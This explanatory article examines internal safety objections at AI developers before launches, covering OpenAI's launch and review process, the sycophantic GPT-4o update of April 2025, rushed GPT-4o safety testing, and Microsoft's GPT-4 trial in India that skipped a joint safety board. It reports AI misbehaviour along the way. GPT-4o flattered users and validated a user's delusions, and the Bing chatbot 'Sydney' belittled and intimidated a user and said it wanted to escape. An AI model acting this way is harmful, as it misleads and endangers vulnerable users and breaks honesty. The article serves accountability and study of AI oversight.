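# Overridden or sidelined internal safety objections before AI model launches

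## How an AI launch is decided and how an objection can fail

An internal safety objection is a warning from inside an AI company that the company should stop, delay or change a launch for safety reasons. It may come from an engineer, a tester, a policy specialist or a body the company set up to review new products. Between 2022 and 2026, some of these warnings became public through company statements, press reports, leaked documents, lawsuits and testimony. The known cases involve products from OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Microsoft, Google and Meta, and in most of them the launch went ahead.

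A launch decision is the decision to give a model, an update or a feature to real users, even a limited group of them. A trial on one per cent of an app's customers counts, because those customers bear any risk the product carries, whether or not they know they are in a trial.

### From candidate model to users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps in a routine update, which are a useful example of how a launch is decided. The company wrote it after withdrawing the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the next case discussed. Other developers use other names for these steps and may take them in a different order.

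Trainers start with a base model already trained on a very large body of data and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses, the company rates them against a set of reward signals (whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it), and training makes higher-rated kinds of response more likely. An update often combines many small adjustments that engineers first tested one by one. The merged model is the candidate for launch, and reviewing it is a chance to see how the adjustments behave together.

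Engineers run the candidate through offline evaluations, which are automated tests that use prepared questions and involve no real users. OpenAI's cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model. After a poor score, the team may well go back to training. But OpenAI described only part of its safety testing as "blocking", not these evaluations.

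Experienced model designers also test the candidate by hand, spending a good deal of time in conversation with it to look for problems that automated tests miss. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". The designers know the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, but their findings are judgements, and sometimes little more than a sense that the tone is wrong. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had no fixed threshold at which such an impression would stop a launch.

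OpenAI's blocking safety evaluations, which a model must pass before the company can launch it, dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used them "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, even where the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement.

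Frontier models, those at the leading edge of capability, go through further checks. Specialists assess whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to break its defences. Outsiders do some of this work. OpenAI lists independent evaluations, reviews of its testing methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check, in which researchers put the candidate model into realistic conversation contexts and estimate how often it would misbehave once released.

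If the team still believes in the candidate, it runs an A/B test. Some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares their thumbs up or down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Because these are real users, someone has already decided on a small-scale launch before the test begins. The measures also have a bias that matters for safety, because they record what people like, and people can like answers that are bad for them.

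The kind of risk determines whether a formal recommendation follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for severe risks, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI's capacity to accelerate AI research. Its rules apply to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but to a smaller update only if that update has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not already address.

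For a launch within those rules, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If safeguards are necessary, a second report describes them and the risk that would remain. The SAG may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The group would not normally review an update that changes only a chatbot's manner.

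Under the framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates then decides. In its account of ordinary updates, OpenAI did not say which position makes the decision.

After a decision to launch, engineers usually widen access in stages and watch what happens. The GPT-4o update reached users over two days, and returning to the previous version took about 24 hours. A quicker remedy is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation starts. Both remedies depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can keep using their copies.

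The strongest models can give people reason to object long before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a later account of the process, divides a model's life into research in sandboxes (closed computing environments), internal deployment (when the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour) and external deployment. A warning about a model may therefore first concern how employees test it or use it at work, and only later its launch.

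### Objections, advice and vetoes

A test result becomes an objection when somebody concludes from it that the company should stop, delay or change the launch, and tells someone else. Suppose that a candidate model gives dangerous medical advice in three of a hundred test conversations. Colleagues may read that result as a reason to wait or as an improvement on the old model's seven. With a blocking evaluation, the company has decided in advance what a failing score means, so the score can halt a launch without anyone having to object. A person, such as an experienced tester, may also object without a measurement. Remarks such as "this feels slightly off" are borderline, because the speaker has reported unease without asking for anything.

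How much an objection can achieve depends on the objector's position. Decision authority is the power to approve or stop a launch. A person or body with a veto has the narrower power to stop a launch without anyone else's agreement. Everyone else can only advise, however senior they are and however formal the document containing their advice.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot block a launch, though an outsider could easily think it can. It has a chair, a defined membership and a duty to review each launch within its scope, and it is responsible for assessing whether the safeguards suffice. It then sends its findings to the company's leadership as recommendations. OpenAI says explicitly that leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair. The chief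 executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

The board of directors is above them. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. But the board can prevent a launch only if it hears of the dispute beforehand. If it hears a month after the launch, it can only order a withdrawal.

Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, or a concern about how the company carries it out, and can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI commits to investigating these reports appropriately, but the framework does not require it to delay the launch while it investigates.

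A rule can also look like a veto but depend on someone's judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. For the details of who decides what is acceptable, OpenAI refers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The newer rules add a written justification for each such judgement, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

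These rules change, so a case has to be read against the version in force at the time. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August, after a model named Astra came near its critical threshold for cyber capabilities. (Hugging Face is a platform on which developers share AI models.) Other companies have their own rules, which distribute the power to stop a launch differently.

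### How an objection fails

The simplest failure is an override, in which the objection reaches the person who decides and that person goes ahead anyway. For example, the head of safety at a company that makes a voice assistant might warn the chief executive that the new version confuses the doses of two common medicines. The chief executive reads the warning, replies that the error is rare and the launch date won't change, and launches. Nobody hid the problem, but they disagreed about the risk, and the chief executive had the authority to decide.

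Sidelining happens lower in the company and tends to leave fewer traces. Colleagues or managers soften an objection, postpone it or leave it unanswered, so it doesn't affect the decision. In an invented example, a tester of a homework app for children reports that the chatbot keeps asking pupils for their home address. The product manager files the report under "after launch", and the vice-president who approves the release never hears of it, so he has not overruled anyone. Whether he should have known is often harder to judge, because a company can arrange its reporting lines so that executives hear bad news late.

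A review is bypassed when the developer's own rules require one before launch and it does not take place. For example, a company might require a child-safety review of every new image feature, and a team under deadline pressure might label its feature a minor update and ship it without one. There may be no objector in such a case, because the people who would have objected never saw the product. It still belongs with the other cases because skipping the review removes the occasion for an objection. It also leaves a permanent gap in the evidence, since nobody can say what the reviewers would have found.

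Each kind of failure requires different evidence. Showing an override requires evidence that the warning reached the decision-maker before the decision. Showing that a warning was sidelined requires the original warning and some evidence of what happened to it on its way to the decision-maker. Showing that a review was bypassed requires the text of the rule, the launch date and the date of the review, if one took place. New evidence can change how an episode is classified. For example, an apparent override becomes a case of sidelining if the chief executive saw only a diluted summary of the warning.

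An objection can also succeed, fully or partly, when the developer cancels the launch, delays it, restricts it to fewer users or adds a safeguard. Partial success is hard to classify. If a reviewer asks for a six-month delay and gets a warning label, the company has changed the launch but overridden most of the objection, and an accurate description has to include both facts.

### What counts as a case, and what one case can prove

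An episode counts as a case if it meets two conditions. First, someone inside the developer or on one of its review bodies gave a warning before the launch, or the developer's rules required a review before it. Second, there is a source for this, which can be an admission by the company, sworn testimony, a document, an allegation in a lawsuit, or a press report based on people with knowledge of the events. These sources differ greatly in strength, and meeting this condition does not prove an allegation true. The test excludes harms that nobody foresaw, criticism from outsiders, and doubts that an employee remembers having but told no one about until the product was in trouble.

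Even a well-documented override proves little about the company where it happened. Suppose that reviewers at each of two developers object to ten launches in a year. The first company stops or changes nine of the launches and overrules one objection, while the second overrules all ten. If one override becomes public at each company, the two look the same from outside. Hardly anyone has a reason to go to a journalist or a court about a launch that was stopped or changed, so the public record omits the nine objections that the first company acted on.

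A company with no known objections may have careful managers, or employees who are afraid to write things down. An override does not by itself show that the decision was wrong. Reviewers whose job is to look for problems will raise some that turn out to be minor, and a chief executive who yielded to every objection would in effect give each reviewer a veto. A single case can establish narrower facts that are easier to check: who knew of the warning, who had the power to act on it, and whether the company followed its own rules on that occasion.

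## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against user ratings

The fullest account of this launch comes from OpenAI itself. On 2 May 2025, a week after it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, the company explained how it had weighed its testers' unease against its users' approval, and admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". The admission is good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent doubts that it then failed to act on. But OpenAI chose which facts to include, and the New York Times later gave a different account of whether the testers had identified the problem before the launch.

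The problem was sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote that the new version went beyond flattery and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists collected examples from users. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health, so the testers' doubts were relevant to safety as well as style, even if the testers didn't realise it.

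### How the training produced flattery

In the April version, OpenAI combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

In its explanation, OpenAI focused mainly on its decision to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

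OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to each signal, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a user describes a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 with users, while a flattering reply scores 5 on the primary signal and 9 with users. If *w* is the share of the total reward that comes from users' marks, the totals are:

- honest reply: 8(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 8 − 4*w*
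- flattering reply: 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 37.5 per cent. Suppose that *w* starts at zero and two changes each raise it by 20 percentage points. The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, by 7.2 to 5.8, but with both the flattering reply scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to favour it. A team that tests the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. OpenAI's real changes were more varied, and not all of them concerned the weight of ratings, but the company described the same kind of interaction.

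OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post about the withdrawal, had blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin gave a further cause, separate from the training. He said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects.

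### What OpenAI knew before the launch

The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good", but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, even though the company's own Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Adler spoke after the launch and from outside the company, so his criticism was not an internal objection, but it does point to the lack of a test for whether the model followed the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy.

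In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the company had just used the same kind of rating to help train the model. The test was likely to come out well whether the answers had improved or had only become more pleasing, so the result was much weaker support for a launch than it appeared.

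According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the expert testers' vibe checks. The company said some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts, whether they put those doubts in writing, or whether any asked for a delay.

These remarks were vague, but OpenAI treated them as a possible reason not to launch. It said it had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

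On this account, OpenAI overrode a vague objection. The hands-on testing took place and the company considered the testers' doubts in making its decision, so it neither bypassed a review nor sidelined the doubts. Who made the decision is unknown. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, and in July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed the approval process and the person accountable for it among its open questions.

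### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It had expected a subtle change and did not announce the update in advance. It estimated that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harmful behaviour. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. Some testers had sensed before Thursday that something was wrong, but OpenAI acted only after the new version had reached everyone and users had persuaded it to.

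### Did OpenAI ignore its experts?

According to OpenAI's post, the company considered the testers' doubts but gave them less weight than the numbers, and the testers had not warned of the problem that occurred. The post therefore does not support the claim that OpenAI ignored its experts. The software developer Simon Willison described the decision more accurately on his blog that day, writing that OpenAI had let its automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks".

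Other summaries differ more from the text. The Georgetown brief says OpenAI went ahead "despite recognized issues", which suggests that someone had already recognised the sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says testers "had been told to focus on tone and style". That would put part of the blame on whoever instructed them, but OpenAI mentioned no such instruction. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* is closer. It says experts had concerns about the chatbot's style of communication and that there was no targeted test for excessive friendliness.

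Whether OpenAI should have waited depends partly on how often its testers find a candidate model slightly off, which it has not published. If they feel this about nine candidates in ten, a manager learns almost nothing from the remark, and a company that always waited would hardly release anything. If they feel it about one in twenty, and those candidates usually turn out badly, it is a serious warning. OpenAI had a reasonable case for preferring measurements to an impression nobody had explained.

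OpenAI could have asked the testers to spend a few more days finding out what felt wrong, but it presented the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update. It gave no reason why the personality change had to launch that week. A short delay would have done little harm, and the testers were the only people in the process whose job was to catch what the automated tests and user ratings missed.

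### What the New York Times reported

In November 2025 a New York Times investigation described a much more definite objection. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI ran A/B tests of a version labelled "HH" internally, which became the favourite because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic in its own vibe check and warned against releasing it. Management approved the release anyway to prioritise engagement.

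In the newspaper's account, a team responsible for the model's behaviour advised against the launch, whereas OpenAI mentioned only a feeling among some testers. The newspaper also reported that the team had named the fault, but OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI overrode a specific and correct warning, and left the most damaging part out of its admission.

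The two versions may differ less than they seem to. OpenAI may have been referring to a formal record of its testing, which does not contain the word "sycophantic", while the newspaper's sources remembered conversations. People who spoke to reporters in November might also have used the word to describe a vaguer worry, since it had become widely known in late April. Messages from before the launch would show who is right, and an investigation by several US states could uncover them. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that New York's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that covers documents on sycophantic behaviour.

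The newspaper's account also changes what "positive signals from users" means. OpenAI wrote that people liked the new version, but according to the Times, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Both descriptions can be true, since OpenAI had itself listed patterns of use among its A/B measures. But return rates don't distinguish people who use a chatbot every day because it is useful from those who do so because they have come to depend on it.

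The Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot explain all of these cases, which span a longer period. One of the three who died, 16-year-old Adam Raine, took his own life on 11 April, two weeks before the update reached users. The rollback did not eliminate sycophancy, because the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with it.

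### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done

OpenAI's most important promise was to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests looked good. In the April case, that would have allowed the testers' unease to outweigh the ratings. The company also undertook to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally;
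- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a new version before launch (an "alpha" phase);
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

When OpenAI promised to block launches, it did not say how many testers must object, how serious their doubts must be, or who decides. It also did not give the testers a veto. The people who approved the April update could therefore hear the same remark again, formally consider it, and still launch.

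Evidence is easiest to find for OpenAI's promise to communicate. On 22 January 2026, its *Model Release Notes* announced that the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant was being made more conversational, the sort of change the company had not announced in April 2025. It was still publishing such notes in August 2026. OpenAI has also published measurements of one of the behaviours it promised to treat as grounds for blocking a launch. *Introducing GPT-5* reported that, with web search, GPT-5's responses were about 45 per cent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. This is evidence of measurement and improvement, but it doesn't show what error rate, if any, would have stopped the launch.

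There is no comparable evidence on the central promise. OpenAI has not publicly identified a launch that it blocked because testers disliked a model that had done well in its tests. It later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but in that case internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The lack of a public example proves little either way, since companies seldom announce the updates they abandon. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not had them independently verified.

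User approval still influences OpenAI. The Decoder reported that the company brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase its daily users by five per cent before the end of the year. None of this breaks a promise, since a chatbot can be friendly without being sycophantic. But the same pressure led OpenAI to favour the ratings in April, and the new procedure has to withstand it.

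### The complaints about GPT-4o's first launch

The first launch of GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, had already led to a dispute about the time allowed for safety testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could keep its launch date. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the tests took one week, and the company sent invitations to the launch party before they began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source told the Post. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) adds that the Safety Advisory Group learned it would have only limited time to analyse the results.

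OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She also said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that all the testing had been done, but on a compressed schedule that was "just not the best way to do it".

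These complaints describe a review that was hurried rather than bypassed. The published summaries of the Post's report do not mention anyone asking before 13 May for the launch to be delayed. That claim came later, from lawyers for Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in August 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the parents' allegation that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had moved up the launch to compete with Google. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that safety staff demanded more time for red teaming and that Altman "personally overruled them".

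If true, this would be a clear override by the head of the company, but the lawyers cite no document or witness for it. For the week of testing they rely on "reports", and the employee they quote on the failed process used the same words as the Post's anonymous source. In June 2026 Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeated both the allegation about Altman and the quotation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more lawsuits, filed by state attorneys general on 14 October 2026, which include claims of insufficient safety testing. Repeating the allegation about Altman in further complaints doesn't add evidence for it, and no court has tested it yet.

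OpenAI has answered only part of this in public. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company stated in its court filing that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family quoted Adam's chats selectively, but does not discuss the testing schedule. Passing the tests also would not settle whether Altman refused a request for more time.

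The Raines' lawyers also dispute the value of those tests. They point to figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but scored 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns, which is how people use a chatbot. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before the 2024 launch.

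OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red teamers tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. The Post's figure of one week therefore fits only the tests for catastrophic risk, not all of OpenAI's safety testing. Outside testers were still working about six weeks after the launch, perhaps on the features that OpenAI had held back.

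## GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo: releases and the safety board that was to review them

The earlier disputes over GPT-4 concern whether a required review took place at all before launch, whereas the complaints about GPT-4o's first launch concerned tests that OpenAI hurried. Much of the evidence became widely known in the spring of 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman and a jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded a competitor, xAI, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to select testimony that made Altman look careless.

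### A joint board for new models

These disputes centre on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them.

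The companies agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a search engine. Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The board's task included finding out what the model could do.

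Microsoft alone then reviewed the finished product, because engineers can add safeguards that the bare model lacks and measure whether they work. A chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, should therefore have passed both the joint board's review of the model and Microsoft's review of the product.

Microsoft did not explain in this description who sat on the board, what happened if the two companies disagreed, or whether the board could veto a release or only advise on it. The quality of the board's early reviews is also uncertain. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in testimony played at the trial that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live coverage by Lopatto (2026). She also compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. The safety board's reviews in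 2022 may not have been very thorough.

### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Other details come from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), the users didn't know they were trying a new model. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance.

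Microsoft also reportedly did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it, since someone there must have known of the plan. Perhaps the staff who gave the advice did not tell their superiors, or perhaps Microsoft asked for an opinion, disliked the answer and started the test without telling OpenAI.

Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. If Altman knew about the test, he kept a breach of the safety procedure from the directors, whose job was to oversee him. Otherwise, the fault lay with Microsoft, or with whoever at OpenAI knew and said nothing. The researcher Jacob Hilton told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", which suggests that the news eventually spread inside OpenAI but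 had little effect.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 also surprised the directors. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that they "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness. But McCauley described the directors' position similarly in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

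### Complaints from Indian users

Some people in India noticed problems with Bing's chatbot months before it became famous. On 23 November 2022, a user, Deepa Gupta, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after she compared it to a robot. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes the exchange in detail. When Gupta warned that she might report the chatbot, it told her that nobody would listen to her or believe her, and called her "alone and powerless". When she suggested sharing screenshots, it called her delusional or paranoid.

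Another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor. The customer service representative who answered on the forum seemed not to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether the post was about Bing. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

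The evidence doesn't establish that GPT-4 insulted Gupta. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those American users got three months later. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The date of Gupta's post fits the reported GPT-4 test, but an older model could have produced the same replies.

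Whichever model it was, Microsoft tested it on real users without a reliable way for their complaints to reach the people running the trial. A company that tests on the public before a safety review depends heavily on noticing problems, but an executive was still denying the complaints three months after they appeared online. The safety board might also have missed the rudeness.

### What Microsoft has admitted

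Microsoft has given three accounts of which models it tested in India. In February 2023 it mentioned only the earlier models. That statement described the start of the tests, so it could be accurate even if Microsoft later switched to GPT-4. When the New York Times later asked about GPT-4 directly, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not included it. The company then reversed itself and confirmed that they had.

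A letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, public by May 2025, described both the denial and the reversal, so Madhyamam is wrong to place the reversal after the New Yorker's April 2026 article. Warren and Trahan attributed the reversal to a whistleblowing report by a former OpenAI employee and to press scrutiny.

Microsoft reportedly admitted that GPT-4 was used in India. The evidence that the test lacked the safety board's approval comes instead from the New Yorker's sources and the sworn testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, which agree. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that it had used the board's review for "several frontier models, including GPT-4", but gave no date for the GPT-4 review. This does not contradict the other evidence, because the review could have come after the Indian test, too late to protect anyone who had taken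 part.

The India test is best classified as a bypassed review, although the published wording of the rule dates from 2023, and the wording in force in 2022 might have left more room for small trials. If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft also overrode an objection from the company that had built the model. OpenAI's managers could not simply order Bing's team to stop.

### A small risk and a bad precedent

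Campbell appeared in court on 7 May 2026 as a witness for Musk. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. She left after OpenAI dissolved the team in late 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she told the jury that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people follow reliably.

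The concession weakens any claim that the Indian test endangered the public, and it is more credible because Musk's side had called the witness to criticise OpenAI. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Her argument about precedent still deserves an answer. The review was supposed to establish what the model could do. This weakens a defense Microsoft could offer, that a review exists to prevent harm and so skipping one for a fairly harmless model does not matter. Anyone who skips the review because the model seems safe is relying on an impression the review was meant to test, and the people who want to launch are the most likely to have that impression. Even if they are right about GPT-4, the next team will remember that the rule was not enforced, and its model may be more dangerous.

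The argument has limits, because someone could use it to defend even a pointless procedure. Companies also need a way to try out a model with little effort. A written exemption for small trials, signed by someone outside the product team, could allow this while preserving the review requirement. As reported, Microsoft went ahead with the Indian test without such an exemption.

### OpenAI's warning about Bing

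OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft again before Bing's chatbot reached the wider public in February 2023. It told Microsoft of the risks of rolling out a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, whose answers were still inconsistent, but Microsoft launched it anyway. The Wall Street Journal reported the warning in June 2023, and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) summarised it.

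Within days, users reported false answers and alarming conversations. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that it was called Sydney, wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him. Microsoft's search chief, Jordi Ribas, said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and the company capped the number of exchanges.

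Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott was partly right, because testers tend to have short, purposeful conversations, unlike Roose's. But Gupta's post about them had been on Microsoft's own forum since November. The limits of lab testing are a reason to study early trials closely, and Microsoft had run its early trial without reading the complaints.

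Microsoft also maintained that it had prepared carefully. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy specialists had worked together to study and reduce the potential harms. In its 2023 account for the British summit, Microsoft described extensive red teaming of the model with OpenAI, followed by many rounds on the chatbot before a limited preview. It listed the cap on exchanges among its risk-management measures, but did not mention that it had tightened the cap only after the chatbot's behaviour made the front page.

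There may have been both a warning and careful preparation. Business Standard does not name who at OpenAI gave the warning or who at Microsoft received it, and does not say whether OpenAI asked for a delay, so Microsoft may have either overridden or sidelined the warning.

OpenAI's motives may also have been mixed. The same report says that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it began testing ChatGPT in public, and that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would steal attention from the new Bing. In early 2023 each company had a commercial interest in the timing of the other's chatbot. Microsoft's managers could therefore have suspected that a competitor was asking them to slow down, though the events of February suggest the warning was right.

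### The disputed approvals for GPT-4

Altman also allegedly told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved several GPT-4 features, when in fact it had approved only one. If true, this was worse than failing to mention the Indian test, because the directors would have had a false assurance and no reason to ask further questions.

The claim should be easy to check, because teams prepared detailed documents for each review and the files should show which features the board considered and what it decided. Until those records are public, the claim remains an allegation, with weaker evidence than there is for the Indian test, which Microsoft has confirmed.

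Altman may also have misinformed the directors through carelessness rather than deceit. If the safety board's early methods were as loose as Toner suggested, people could have left the same meeting with different ideas of what the board had approved. An executive might have assumed that approval of the model covered every feature built on it.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' opinion

The evidence is better for a later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman had told her the company's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Futurism's *Under Oath* reported the exchange after the court played the recording on 6 May 2026.

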